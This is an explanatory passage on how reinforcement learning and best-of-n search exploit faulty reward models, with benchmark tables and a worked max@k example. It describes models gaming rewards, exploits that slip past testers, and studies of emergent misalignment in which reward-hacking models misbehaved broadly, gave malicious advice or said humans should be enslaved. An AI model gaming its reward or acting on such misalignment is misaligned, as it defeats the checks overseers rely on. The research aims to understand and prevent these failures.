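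Before this training, the model's 32 candidates included a correct answer on 60 percent of the problems, but the verifier chose a correct one on only 26.8 percent. The training method with the highest best-of-32 accuracy had the verifier choose a candidate, then rewarded the policy only if that candidate was correct. The policy learns to avoid wrong answers that the verifier would choose, so it can compensate for some of the reward model's errors. This method requires access to the true reward during training.

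Ordinary reinforcement learning can make the policy worse at supplying candidates. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, it lowered pass@16 from 61.6 to 59.8 percent, while training for the search raised it to 67.1 percent. *The Best of N Worlds* measures the same effect with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

| Training | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 128 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 128 attempts |
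|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| Reward for the share of tests passed | 25.7% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |
| Reward only for passing every test | 9.2% | 22.7% | 11.7% | 23.0% |

In the middle row, training gains about five points on single attempts and loses about two with 128 attempts. Training makes the policy more confident, and it almost never samples solutions that were rare before. If the chance of a correct solution drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance of finding one in 128 attempts drops from 72 to 12 percent. The last row looks like the sparse-reward problem, one of the listed causes of the reward-result gap.

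The remedy in *The Best of N Worlds*, max@k optimization, replaces each answer's reward with a credit based on the best reward in every group of $k$ answers that contains it. Suppose four answers earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and $k$ is 2. Adding up the best reward in each of an answer's three pairs, and dividing by the six possible pairs, gives credits of 0.33, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.45. The second answer's reward is more than twice the first's, but they get the same credit because the best rewards in their pairs are the same (0.5, 0.6 and 0.9). The method improved the best reward among $k$ attempts by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training objectives.

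These declines are measured as if the system could recognize a correct answer among 128. If the reward model often picks the wrong candidate, losing some rare correct solutions does less harm, and the improvement in single attempts may matter more.

### Finding, reusing and correcting exploits

Two systems equally far from the base policy can still differ in how they find the reward model's errors. An exploit might take three unusual steps, each of which the base policy takes one time in 1,000. The base policy would then produce the whole exploit once in a billion answers, so best-of-64 would return it at most 64 times in a billion. Reinforcement learning can produce it much more often if each step raises the score a little on its own. It needs a few thousand samples to find the first step, makes that step common, and then searches for the second from there. Expert iteration can also build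 up the exploit step by step. If only the complete exploit raises the score, neither method can build it up this way, and a run that draws a million answers has a 0.1 percent chance of sampling it even once.

A trained policy can also carry an exploit from one prompt to others, because the update that makes the exploit more likely on one prompt changes weights used on every prompt. The exploit may then appear on prompts where no search from the base policy would have found it. Best-of-n samples from the same base policy each time, so exploiting the reward model on one query doesn't make exploitation more likely on the next, but best-of-n also doesn't learn to avoid the error. If the reward model generally overrates long answers, best-of-n will favor them on every query as long as that reward model is used.

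When developers fix the reward model, both best-of-n and a planner change their choices at the next query. A trained policy keeps the exploit until further training removes it, and that can start slowly. Suppose the simple policy with one logit per answer gives the exploit 99.9 percent of the time, and the corrected reward model scores the exploit 0 and everything else 1. The exploit's logit then falls at a rate of $0.999 \times 0.001$, or about 0.001, because the policy almost never samples a better answer and so gets little training signal. If the policy gave the exploit only half the time, the rate would be 0.25, about 250 times as fast. Developers can return to an earlier copy of the policy, but they must then repeat the training.

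One disadvantage of search is that its exploits can be harder to detect. When a trained policy uses an exploit all the time, testers can easily spot it before release, as the annotators did in the Atari games. A small test can easily miss an exploit that best-of-n returns only occasionally. Using both methods carries the risks of both, because the search then draws its candidates from a policy that has already learned to exploit some of the reward model's faults.

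### When reward hacking spreads

A policy trained to exploit its reward may also change in ways unrelated to the reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the experiment as following language models from pretraining through reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its own production models. Models that discovered ways to hack those tasks later behaved badly in unrelated situations. "Emergent misalignment" is the usual name for this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehavior.

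It is less clear how much the effect depends on the setup. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* notes that the Anthropic study also used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model learns from generated documents before reinforcement learning begins. The post reports a milder outcome for a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. That model learned hacks suited to particular contexts and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned. Its bad behavior was almost entirely limited to pursuing reward when reward was easy to get. What a model has read about reward hacking may affect what it concludes about itself when it starts to hack, but the two setups differ in several ways, so comparing them can't establish this. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied the question outside Anthropic's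 production environments and found part of the effect there.

All of this evidence comes from training, so it doesn't show what selection alone would do. Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a hack selected yesterday can't affect the model's answer to an unrelated question in a new conversation today. Within one conversation or long task, however, the selected text stays in context and the model continues from it. If an agent's search picks a dishonest shortcut at step 5, the agent reads that shortcut at step 6 and might keep acting dishonestly. An experiment could test this by running best-of-n with a faulty reward on coding tasks, then asking unrelated questions both in the same conversation and in a fresh one.

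Distillation removes the protection that unchanged weights give, because any hacks among the answers the search selected become training examples. Supervised training can spread bad behavior too. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* cites Betley and colleagues' original 2025 demonstration of emergent misalignment, in which plain fine-tuning on insecure code led models to give malicious advice and assert that humans should be enslaved. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning at least produces a fixed set of winning answers before any weights change, so developers can read them and remove the hacks they recognize.
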